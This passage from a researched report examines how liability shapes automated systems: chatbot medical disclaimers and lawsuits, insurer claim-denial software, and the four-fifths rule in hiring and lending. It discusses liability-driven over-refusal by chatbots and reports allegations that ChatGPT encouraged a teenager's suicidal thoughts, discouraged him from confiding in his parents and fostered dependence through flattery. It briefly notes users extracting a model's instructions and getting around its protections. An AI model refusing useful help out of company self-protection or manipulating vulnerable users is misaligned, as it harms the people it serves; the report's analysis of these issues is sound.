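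Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so such advice may have remained common while disclaimers vanished. No one seems to have repeated the test on the much newer models that people use in late 2026.

Disclaimers did not become more common, as they should have if legal fear always added caution. They cost almost nothing to add, and a company with more users asking about their health has more people who might sue. The choice of which answers carried disclaimers was also odd for a legal precaution. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on drug safety, where a mistake can kill quickly. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, over a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. They allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according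 to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

Competition is one plausible explanation for the decline in disclaimers, since users tire of warnings and can switch to a chatbot that leaves them out. Accuracy is another, since the models that diagnosed medical images best tended to give the fewest disclaimers. A company can also put its warnings in its terms of use, which few users read. OpenAI uses its terms to tell people not to treat answers as a substitute for professional advice. In October 2025 it also barred customers from using its services for tailored medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement, then said that ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right, because developers don't publish their reasons for such changes.

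The tests ended four months before the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI. They show that developers let disclaimers disappear while few people were suing, but not what developers did once the lawsuits began.

### From one suit in Florida to 33 in San Francisco

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The company runs Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. Garcia alleged that her son's intimate conversations with the platform's characters led to his death, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had just rehired them in a $2.7 billion deal.

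In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She allowed product liability claims over the app's design rather than the ideas in the conversations, and declined to decide at that stage that the chatbot's words were protected speech. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* slightly overstates the result in its headline. The parties then settled, so no appeal court reviewed her reasoning. The settlement became public in January 2026.

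Conway also kept Google and the founders in the case, as Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, has emphasised. Character Technologies' bankruptcy filing in October 2026 shows why a plaintiff would want a richer defendant. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company told the court its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it short of cash. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property. A verdict as large as the one against Tesla in Florida would be twelve times that amount.

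The company hoped to complete a sale by early December and said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would otherwise wind the platform down. People with unsettled claims against it now have to compete with its other creditors.

In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed the first suit in the litigation against OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. Seven more suits followed in November. In February 2026, a judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases in California's state courts, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By 1 December there were 33 cases, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).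 None appears to have produced a verdict.

A central question in the coordinated cases is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would put it outside product liability law and require the families to prove negligence. The distinction matters little in the many states that in effect apply a negligence test to products. It matters more in California, where a company may have to prove that a design's benefits outweighed its risks once a plaintiff shows that the design caused an injury.

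Another suit concerns ordinary medical advice. A Florida pastor is suing OpenAI because he says ChatGPT's answers led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. A couple are suing Google because they say its Gemini chatbot, on a school laptop, coached their 13-year-old daughter in planning her suicide. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that this case reached federal court in California in November.

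States are also suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general followed on 14 October. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also object to ChatGPT's flattery and imitated emotion, which they say make users dependent. OpenAI could respond to the first charge by making ChatGPT safer or, more cheaply, by promising less, but the second is harder to address without changing the product.

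### What the companies changed

| Date | Change | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announced stricter content limits for under-18s | A lawsuit (*Garcia*), the same week |
| March 2025 | Character.AI began sending parents weekly activity reports | Lawsuits, including a second in Texas |
| September 2025 | OpenAI began moving distressed users to a slower, more careful model | A lawsuit (*Raine*), although related work had begun earlier |
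| September 2025 | ChatGPT gained parental controls, with alerts about a teenager in acute distress | The same lawsuit |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s | Lawsuits, a federal inquiry and a proposed federal law |
| January 2026 | ChatGPT began estimating users' ages and restricting those it judged to be minors | *Raine* and the federal inquiry, both before OpenAI announced the plan |

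The timing makes it likely that lawsuits sped up these changes. OpenAI promised parental controls on the day the Raines sued and delivered them five weeks later. But such features take more than a day to design, and some work was under way before the suit. Earlier that August, OpenAI had introduced reminders to take a break and said it was improving how ChatGPT detected distress. On the day of the suit, it also acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, which it must have learned from its own observations.

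A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know are minors to take breaks. By then both companies had already made most of the changes in the table.

No published study measures whether any of these changes reduced suicide or self-harm. The nearest evidence comes from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI also found that an updated model met its standards in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Better answers probably help, but OpenAI wrote both the standards and the test, and the test didn't measure deaths.

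Limits for minors also do not cover many of the people in the lawsuits. The motion to coordinate the California cases described five deaths, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the ages as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Age checks and parental controls could not have helped the three adults. Companies have good reasons to start with children, who are more vulnerable and whose parents have persuaded legislators to act. But a company that protected only minors would avoid lawsuits from the most sympathetic plaintiffs while leaving many other users at risk.

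Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, after the new safeguards arrived. His father's suit alleges that ChatGPT drew Mathias into dark philosophical conversations and romanticised death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, calls the safeguards insufficient. It isn't public whether ChatGPT had identified Mathias as a minor. His father told reporters that the family had never worried about the chatbot, which exposes a weakness in parental controls, since they rely on a parent already suspecting that they are needed.

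### Referrals as a legal defence

In its November 2025 response to the Raines' suit, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use by using it without a parent's consent and getting around its protections. The Raines blame what ChatGPT said in the rest of the conversation. Another referral is unlikely to help a user who has already ignored 99, but each one adds to the company's defence. An engineer trying to prevent a death would treat the repetition as a sign that the default response had failed and that a person needed to step in.

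In an amended complaint, the Raines alleged that OpenAI's 2022 rules required the model to refuse conversations about self-harm, and that the company later required it to keep talking because it wanted people to use ChatGPT for longer. There is also a clinical case for the change, because a suicidal person whom the chatbot cuts off may not turn to anyone else. Either motive would lead to much the same written rule, but the two would call for different behavior from the chatbot hours into such a conversation.

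### What developers tell their models about liability

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publish long documents on how their models should behave. Both companies mention their own legal exposure and warn against too much caution.

In its February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm as one of the goals of its rules. It instructed the model to answer medical, legal and financial questions with information but not regulated advice, to keep any disclaimer short and to suggest a professional where appropriate. It also discouraged needless hedging, which may help explain why GPT-4.5 gave no disclaimers when Sharma and colleagues tested it.

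*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic trains Claude to hold. An earlier version, which a user extracted from one of the company's models in late 2025, compared Claude to a friend with a doctor's knowledge, who gives real information instead of "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". Under the published version, Claude should still give frank advice suited to the person's situation, and needless caveats count as a failing. Claude must also point people to emergency services when a life is at risk, whatever the business using Claude has instructed.

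But in its constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to weigh the legal, financial and reputational harm its behaviour could cause the company. Beyond that, Anthropic's interests should get no special weight in Claude's advice. This seems to be the closest any public document comes to including a developer's liability in a deployed system's objective. OpenAI's goal guided the people who wrote its rules, whereas Anthropic asks the model to consider the company's exposure. Anthropic doesn't give a number for this weighting, so outsiders can't work out how much risk to a user would balance a given risk to the company.

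In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany interprets the constitution as generally putting Anthropic's interests ahead of users'. That goes further than the passage on legal harm, which limits how much those interests should count. His other objection, that the constitution contains little about what the more specific guidelines it allows for are or where they come from, is harder to answer. These guidelines can cover "where to draw lines on medical, legal, or psychological advice", which would determine most of what Claude tells a sick person.

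### When a refusal does more harm than a mistake

Suppose 200 people with a serious illness describe their symptoms to a chatbot. Half can easily see a doctor and half can't afford to. If the chatbot refuses to answer and tells them to see a doctor, 95 of the first group go but only 20 of the second, who have no particular reason to think the visit is worth the expense. If it answers, it correctly tells 90% of each group that they need urgent care and wrongly reassures the rest. Everyone in the first group who gets this specific warning goes, as do 60% of those who get it in the second.

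| Left untreated | Chatbot refuses | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people who can easily see a doctor | 5 | 10 |
| 100 people who can't afford one | 80 | 46 |
| Total | 85 | 56 |

Answering leaves 29 fewer people untreated than refusing, but it does slightly more harm to people who have a doctor. To improve on a refusal, the chatbot would have to be right more than 95% of the time for people who have a doctor, but only more than a third of the time for people who can't afford one. A level of caution that suits the first group is therefore far too strict for the second.

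The company's costs, however, favor refusing, as they did for Doctronic's prescription renewals. The chatbot wrongly reassures 20 people if it answers and none if it refuses, and each of the 20 has a transcript to show a lawyer. If the company considered only what it might have to pay, it would refuse everyone. Most developers haven't done this, presumably because a chatbot that won't discuss health would lose customers.

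The 90% in the example may be too high. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave almost 1,300 British adults invented medical scenarios and asked what they would do. People who consulted a chatbot chose the right kind of care less than 45% of the time, no better than people who used their usual sources. The chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when the researchers gave them the whole scenario, but people using them named one in about a third of cases, partly because they left out important details. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

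If the invented chatbot were right only 45% of the time, 73 of the 100 people without a doctor would go untreated, still fewer than the 80 who would if it refused to answer. But 55 of the 100 people with a doctor would also go untreated, up from 5. The example also leaves out healthy people whom the chatbot sends to a doctor unnecessarily, which costs the most for those who pay for the visit themselves.

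A chatbot could give a more useful answer by asking about missing details, saying how urgent the problem is and naming care that the person can afford. Telling a user to "see a doctor" gives the company the same legal defence whether or not the user can pay for one. Adding the address of a free clinic does little to strengthen that defence, so a company concerned only with lawsuits has little reason to have its chatbot provide one.

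## Benefit and injury claims: denials that few people contest

An insurer can harm someone just by refusing to pay money it owes, and it keeps that money unless someone contests the decision. Software makes it much quicker to deny claims in bulk, but claimants still have to contest each denial separately.

### What a wrong denial costs the insurer

Suppose that a health insurer wrongly denies a $10,000 claim, that 1% of patients in this position appeal, and that 90% of those who appeal win. The insurer's expected repayment is

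0.01 × 0.90 × $10,000 = $90.

The insurer gains $9,910 on average by denying the claim. If there is also a 1.5% chance that a court orders it to pay $1 million for bad faith, which roughly means refusing a claim without a reasonable basis, the expected cost rises by $15,000 and the insurer loses $5,090 on average. Even a 1% chance of such an award would eliminate the gain.

These costs could enter the software through its threshold. Suppose that a program estimates the probability that the insurer owes the money. If wrongly denying a claim and wrongly paying one each count as a $10,000 mistake, the program should approve any claim with a probability above 50%. If the insurer instead enters its own $90 cost for a wrong denial, the formula for hospital alarms gives a threshold of

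$10,000 ÷ ($10,000 + $90) = 99.1%.

The program would then deny a claim that was 95% likely to be valid. The right threshold may well be below 50%, because a patient who goes without treatment can lose far more than $10,000.

No public document shows a health insurer setting a threshold this way. Insurers have to keep customers, doctors and regulators reasonably content. Many employers also pay their workers' claims themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan, so the employer gets the immediate saving from a denial. The insurer still benefits from keeping claims low because that helps it keep the contract.

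### Why the bad-faith award is often missing

In most states, a policyholder can sue an insurer that unreasonably refuses to pay, and can recover losses beyond the benefit, and sometimes punitive damages. But most Americans under 65 get health insurance through an employer, and a 1974 federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), governs most of those plans.

The leading case on what these patients can recover is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004). Aetna had refused to pay for the arthritis drug Juan Davila's doctor prescribed. He took another drug and, he alleged, had a severe reaction that put him in the hospital. Ruby Calad's doctor wanted her to stay in the hospital longer after surgery, but a Cigna nurse decided she didn't qualify. Calad went home and had to return with complications. Both patients sued under a Texas law that required health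 plans to use ordinary care.

The Court ruled unanimously that ERISA preempted their claims. Both were complaining about benefits under an employer's plan, and Congress had meant ERISA's remedies to be the only ones. Those remedies let a patient recover the benefit, but generally not compensation for harm caused by going without it. If the extra days in hospital would have cost $4,000 and the complications did $200,000 of harm, the insurer would owe the $4,000 and perhaps the patient's legal fees.

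The Court pointed out that the patients could have paid for the treatment themselves and sued for the money, or asked a judge for an urgent order. The first option is useless to anyone who can't afford the treatment, and the second requires finding a lawyer quickly. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed with the result but complained of a "regulatory vacuum", in which federal law blocks nearly all state remedies and provides few of its own. She hoped that patients might win fuller compensation under a part of ERISA that allows "equitable relief".

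Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, has different rules again.

| Type of cover | What a wrongly denied patient can usually recover |
|---|---|
| Employer plan under ERISA | The benefit, and sometimes legal fees |
| Policy bought directly, under state law | The benefit, further losses, and sometimes punitive damages |
| Medicare Advantage | The benefit, through a federal appeals process |

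Federal law also preempts many state claims against Medicare Advantage plans. But a plan that upholds its own denial of care must automatically send the case to an outside reviewer. This makes a mistaken denial more likely to be corrected, but it doesn't penalize the plan financially as a bad-faith award would.

### How many people appeal

The best official figures cover insurance that people buy for themselves on HealthCare.gov. According to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, insurers denied 19% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, or about 85 million claims. Customers appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, about 0.3%. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, although its raw counts give 63%.

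| | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeed | Expected repayment per $10,000 denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1% | 90% | $90 |
| HealthCare.gov plans, 2024 | 0.3% | 34–37% | About $11 |
| Medicare Advantage, requests for approval before treatment, 2023 | 11.7% | 81.7% | About $960 |

The HealthCare.gov figure understates how often people appeal denials based on medical necessity. Insurers attribute 25% of their denials to administrative reasons, such as duplicate or late claims, and only 5% to a judgement that the care wasn't medically necessary. If every appeal concerned that 5%, the appeal rate for those denials would be about 6% and the expected repayment a little over $200, still only about 2% of the claim. The Medicare Advantage patients hadn't yet had the treatment, so they and their doctors had more reason to appeal.

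The success rates of appeals don't measure how many denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The 2023 complaint against UnitedHealth over its nH Predict software alleges a 90% error rate on the grounds that patients win about 90% of their appeals, but it also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, appeals have overturned fewer than 1 in 500 denials and provide almost no evidence about the rest.

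### nH Predict and the length of a nursing home stay

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for instance in a nursing home. UnitedHealth acquired it in 2020 when it bought naviHealth, a company that manages such care, for more than $1 billion. The news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the software predicted, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. UnitedHealth has said that the tool is only a guide.

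If STAT is right about the target, the target matters more than the algorithm. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Even if staff could meet the target on average across many patients, they would have little room to depart from the software's prediction, regardless of who signed the decision.

Several surviving patients and the families of others who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims but let them argue that the company had broken its contracts, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that the court then refused to restrict the first stage of evidence-gathering to the named patients. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records on whether it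 had designed the software to override doctors, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

In the *Joint Status Report* (2025), UnitedHealth argued that the Medicare Act preempts the whole case, that the patients should have finished the official appeals first, and that they had sued the wrong party. The patients' *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) describes part of their loss as an overpayment. They say they paid premiums for a proper review of their claims and would have paid less had they known that software would replace it. That theory could cover people who never appealed, but it measures the value of the missing review rather than the harm to someone sent home too early. As of August 2026, the two sides had not yet argued whether the case could proceed as a class action, and no court had decided whether nH Predict replaced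 anyone's judgement.

A Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* cites a Senate report as finding that claims software contributed to a surge in such denials among the largest insurers. The timing is consistent with that finding, but insurers relaxed their approval rules early in the pandemic, which made the 2020 rate an unusually low baseline.

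### PxDx and the 1.2-second review

Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checks whether the treatment on a bill matches the patient's diagnosis. When it doesn't, a Cigna doctor can deny the claim. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* cites a report by the news organisation ProPublica that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

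Cigna called the report "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits misunderstood how the process works. It also said that PxDx handles common, inexpensive procedures that patients have already had, so it doesn't stop anyone getting care. That may be true, but a patient can still end up with the bill. In its formal answer to the California lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

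In March 2025 the court allowed part of the case to continue. Courthouse News reports that three of the six patients lost their claims because, by Cigna's account, PxDx had never evaluated their bills. The court also dismissed everyone's claim for the benefits themselves. The only remaining ERISA claim relies on the equitable relief section, which Ginsburg had hoped would help patients. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the two sides had agreed to share witness interviews with a similar case in Connecticut, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

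| | Allegation | Company's answer | Court rulings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | Software replaced the clinicians whom the contracts promised | The tool is a guide | Contract claims may continue, and UnitedHealth must disclose records |
| PxDx | Doctors denied claims in bulk without reading them | It isn't an algorithm, and the patients misunderstand it | Three patients may continue with some of their claims |

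Neither court has ruled on whether the allegations are true. At this stage, a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would give the patients a plausible legal claim.

### Laws that require a human decision

Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified health professional to make any denial based on medical necessity. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have passed laws with similar aims. We don't yet have good evidence on whether any of these laws changed denial rates. KFF's figures for 2024 are too early to show an effect, and they leave out California's own marketplace, where insurers denied 21% of in-network claims in 2023. State insurance laws also don't apply to health plans in which employers pay the claims themselves, and KFF notes that these plans cover most insured people under 65.

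Cigna's doctors signed the PxDx denials, which shows how little protection a human decision may provide. At $200 an hour, 1.2 seconds of a doctor's time costs less than 7 cents, while a ten-minute review would cost about $33. For a $100 test, the invented insurer's expected repayment after an appeal is only 90 cents, so a rule setting the time or evidence required for a denial would deter denials far more than the threat of an appeal. It would also protect patients who never appeal. But a doctor can spend ten minutes on a file and still feel bound by a target, so how often reviewers overrule the software matters here too.

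EU law goes further in one respect. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's highest court held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the company using it relies heavily on it. A person's sign-off at the end would then not make the decision human.

American federal policy is moving the other way. The Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI, and traditional Medicare has begun a trial in which contractors use AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Human clinicians have to review the denials, but the contractors earn a share of the spending they avert, which gives them a direct reason to want more denials.

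### Colossus and the price of pain

Insurers were tuning software to the cost of settlements long before the current wave of AI. One such program, Colossus, recommends how much to offer people for the pain and suffering caused by an injury, mostly after car crashes. It began in 1988 at an Australian government insurer that was losing money, and Allstate introduced it in 1995 and 1996. It follows rules that people wrote and does not learn from data by itself.

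The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010) explains how Allstate used Colossus. A claims adjuster enters the medical details. Colossus matches them against about 600 injury profiles and applies some 10,000 rules to give the injury severity points. A curve then converts the points into dollars. The adjuster enters medical bills, lost wages and the victim's share of the fault separately, and Colossus adds or subtracts them.

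*Low Ball* (Romano and Hunter, 2012) lists many of Colossus's medical inputs, including treatments, medication, tests, hospital stays, pain, restricted movement and gaps in treatment. The doctor's prognosis is critical, because an adjuster who records an injury as resolved will get a lower figure than one who records continuing complaints and future treatment. Mark Romano knows the software well because he was Allstate's top Colossus expert before he joined the Consumer Federation of America, which published the report. But he was also campaigning against the way insurers used it.

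An insurer can set its own price through the curve. Plitt (2013) explains in *When Using Colossus Independent Judgment Is a Must* that each insurer customises the software to its settlement philosophy and claims history. First, experienced adjusters agree on values for a set of invented injuries. The insurer then runs old claims through Colossus and compares the recommendations with what it paid. After that, it periodically "tunes" the curve to match recent settlements. Allstate did so every 12 to 18 months, separately for each of 119 regions.

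Tuning relies on the payment rate, which is the total paid on a group of claims divided by the total Colossus recommended. The target is 1. Romano and Hunter allege that an insurer could cut every offer by entering a false rate. If the insurer had paid exactly what Colossus recommended but entered a rate of 1.25, the software would lower a $10,000 recommendation to $8,000.

Offers could also fall without anyone falsifying anything. Suppose adjusters treat the recommendation as a ceiling and settle for 95% of it on average. The payment rate is then 0.95, so the next tuning lowers the curve by 5%. If adjusters keep settling for 95% of each new recommendation, five rounds of tuning will bring a $10,000 offer down to about $7,700. Colossus would still accurately predict what people accept, but its own recommendations would be pushing that amount down. Some insurers also left jury verdicts out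 of the data, so the curve reflected claimants who settled and not those who took their cases to a verdict.

Documents from a class action show that lower payments were a selling point. Computer Sciences Corporation, which sold Colossus, advertised average savings of 19.8%, and one of its vice presidents agreed that insurers could tune it up and down like a water spigot. Romano and Hunter quote an Allstate memo that described Colossus as "tuned about 20% less" than the company's regional averages. Nothing public about driverless cars or chatbots comes nearly as close to a written setting for the cost of claims. The memo doesn't prove that Allstate underpaid people. The company's injury payments had been rising faster than inflation and its competitors' payments, so the older settlements might have been too generous.

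The savings also faded. The Insurance Services Office, a rival vendor with an obvious reason to belittle Colossus, estimated that they usually shrank to between 1% and 7% because adjusters learned which answers produced the offers they thought claimants deserved. In its sales pitch, the company presented adjusters' ability to overrule the software as a problem to fix, and promised that its own product would report those who kept rerunning a claim to get a higher number.

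### What the regulators required

Insurance Journal reported that Allstate agreed in 2010 to pay $10 million to 45 states after an 18-month examination. Examiners analysed data on nearly two million claims and reviewed more than a million pages of documents. They found no "institutional issues involving underpayment", but they did not open individual claim files, so they could not check whether adjusters had entered injuries correctly. A New York official told PropertyCasualty360 (2010) that the Colossus software had not always accounted for regional differences or recent settlements, but that there was "nothing wrong with using this software" if an insurer did it properly.

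Allstate had to follow written rules for tuning Colossus, audit the results and tell claimants that it might use the software. It could not require adjusters to base settlements solely on the software's figure, or reward them for settling above or below it. The $10 million went to the regulators, largely to train examiners, and none of it went to claimants. Allstate admitted no fault.

Romano and Hunter object that the ban on incentives did not cover the adjusters' managers, many of whom could earn bonuses, and that the examiners never interviewed Romano. They also wanted claimants to see the report Colossus produced on their injuries. That seems the most useful of their proposals, because a claimant whose neck still hurt would know what to dispute if the report listed the injury as "resolved." The class action did more for claimants than the regulators did, paying its members over $400 million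 according to Romano and Hunter.

### Did having a lawyer raise the offer?

Neither description of Colossus lists having a lawyer as an input, but Allstate did pay more to claimants who had one. For soft-tissue injuries in minor crashes, it paid an average of $3,464 to people without a lawyer and $7,450 to people with one. These figures come from Allstate's consultants, McKinsey, by way of a book quoted in Property Insurance Coverage Law's *How and Why an Insurance Company Might Make Money by Dissuading Policyholders*. After a typical one-third fee, people with a lawyer would have kept about $4,970, still 43% more than people without one.

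Some of that gap presumably reflects worse injuries, since badly hurt people have more reason to hire a lawyer. But Allstate evidently thought lawyers mattered, because the same account describes a goal of keeping them out of claims. In most states, a person hit by an insurer's customer can't sue the insurer for bad faith and can only sue the driver, so a low offer to someone without a lawyer is fairly safe for the insurer.

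### Who contests a denial

Official figures count health insurance appeals by insurer, so they can't show whether income, health, education or language affects who appeals. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of insured adults believed they had a right to appeal a denial to a government agency or independent expert, including 58% of people on Medicare, 45% on Medicaid and 34% with Marketplace plans. Low income alone can't explain these differences, since people on Medicaid were more likely to know of this right than Marketplace customers, who are generally better off. People on Medicare were the most aware of it, even though older patients rarely sue after medical injuries.

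People who know they can appeal may also not do so. Only about one in ten people who had a problem with their insurance had filed a formal appeal. Filing one can mean understanding a technical letter, collecting medical records and meeting a deadline, which is presumably harder for people with little education or limited English. Serious illness could make an appeal less likely, because it saps a patient's energy, or more likely, because it gives the patient more reason to appeal and brings them into contact with doctors who may appeal on their behalf.

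These differences could bias the software's decisions if an insurer learned about its mistakes only from appeals. Suppose it wrongly denies 1,000 claims from each of two groups, and that 12% of the first group and 1% of the second appeal. If 90% of the appeals succeed, the records will contain 108 errors for the first group and 9 for the second. A model trained on those records would learn to deny claims from the second group more often, even without any data on income or language. There is no public evidence that a health insurer's model does this. An insurer could check by having independent doctors review a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

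## Hiring, lending and renting: building to the legal test

Software that screens job applicants, borrowers or tenants can break American discrimination law even if nobody meant it to. Disparate impact is discrimination shown by a rule's unequal effects on protected groups, without proof of intent. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where a power company required a high-school diploma and an intelligence test for jobs in which neither had much to do with performance. Federal agencies published a numerical benchmark for disparate impact in hiring, whereas no law sets how many sepsis cases a hospital alarm may miss.

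### The four-fifths rule

The number comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other agencies adopted in 1978. An employer divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the group it selects most often. Agencies generally treat a ratio below four fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of disparate impact. If an employer selects 50% of one group and 36% of another, the ratio is

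36% ÷ 50% = 0.72.

Raising the second group's rate to 40% brings the ratio to 0.80. The 0.80 threshold is only a rule of thumb. A small employer can fall below it by chance, and a large employer above it can still lose a case if the gap is too consistent to be due to chance. British law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination, but no fixed ratio.

A disparate impact case has three steps, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sets out in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes an unequal effect. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

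An employer whose ratio is above 0.80 will often avoid the second and third steps. The guidelines also don't require it to have a validation study, which is evidence that a test predicts job performance. Most of the legal benefit therefore comes from reaching 0.80. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the employer in the example gets there by selecting 40 more people from the second group. Selecting another 100 would close the gap entirely but would reduce the employer's legal risk by much less.

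### How hiring vendors reached 0.80

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) examined the websites of 18 companies that sold software for assessing job applicants. Three named the four-fifths rule, and four more made general claims of compliance or of controlling unequal effects. HireVue and pymetrics gave the most detail. They built a model and tested its selection rates for each group. If the rates differed too much, they removed or reduced the weight of features closely correlated with race or sex, then tested the model again. Both companies reported that this often narrowed the gap greatly with little loss of accuracy.

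The law also ruled out a more accurate way to equalize selection rates, which was to rank applicants within their own group and take the top 40% of each. The US Employment Service used to report scores on its aptitude test as rankings within each group. The Justice Department challenged the practice in 1986, and Congress banned it in 1991. Vendors therefore use race and sex when they build a model but not when they score an applicant. Discarding features can remove useful information, so the model may get worse at telling strong candidates from weak ones within each group.

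Here vendors built a legal threshold into the design as a constraint and advertised it. Their motive is less certain. Raghavan and colleagues suggest that vendors were catering to employers' fear of lawsuits, which is plausible because employers are legally responsible for their hiring decisions. But the ratio is also easy to explain to customers, and a vendor that simply wanted fairer hiring might have started with it too.

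The study describes vendors' claims from 2019, which could not be checked against their models. Some products have changed since. HireVue, for example, announced in 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. The ratio is still used, partly because New York City has required employers to publish it since 2023.

### What a passing ratio can hide

An employer can raise the ratio to 0.80 without helping the group with the lower selection rate. If it cuts the first group's rate from 50% to 45% and leaves the second group's at 36%, it passes.

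The ratio also doesn't measure whether the model picks the right people. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, 50 of whom would do the job well. The model selects 50 people from the first group, 45 of them good. It selects 40 from the second group, 20 of them good, which is no better than picking at random. The ratio is 0.80, but a good applicant has a 90% chance of selection in the first group and 40% in the second. The employer will also find that half of its hires from the second group do badly, and may blame the group instead of the software. Raghavan and colleagues consider this kind of gap in accuracy a top-level concern, but they found that the law gives vendors little incentive to correct it.

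Combined characteristics can disappear in the averages. In this invented example, each group has 100 applicants.

| | Selected |
|---|---|
| White men | 50 |
| White women | 50 |
| Black men | 50 |
| Black women | 32 |

The employer selects 50% of white applicants and 41% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.82. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is also 0.82. But the employer selects Black women at 0.64 times the rate of white men, a gap it won't detect if it tests race and sex separately.

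An employer usually can't calculate a ratio for disability, because American law restricts what it may ask about an applicant's health. Disabilities also vary so much that one average would mean little. A video assessment could mark down people whose speech or facial expressions are unusual and still pass every test for race and sex. To prevent this, an employer would have to examine what the assessment measures and offer another way to take it.

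### Searching for a fairer lending model

The third step of a disparate impact case gives a company a reason to look for less discriminatory alternatives before a plaintiff does. Machine learning makes this much easier, because developers can train many models on the same data, and models with the same overall accuracy often give different results for the same person. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes that developers who make some effort can almost certainly find a model with a smaller gap between groups than their first. By then, several federal and state regulators had told companies to search for one, according to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024).

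Suppose a lender has trained four models to predict who will repay a loan.

| Model | Correct predictions | Group 1 approved | Group 2 approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.2% | 60% | 45% | 0.75 |
| B | 90.1% | 58% | 49% | 0.84 |
| C | 89.9% | 59% | 53% | 0.90 |
| D | 87.0% | 57% | 55% | 0.96 |

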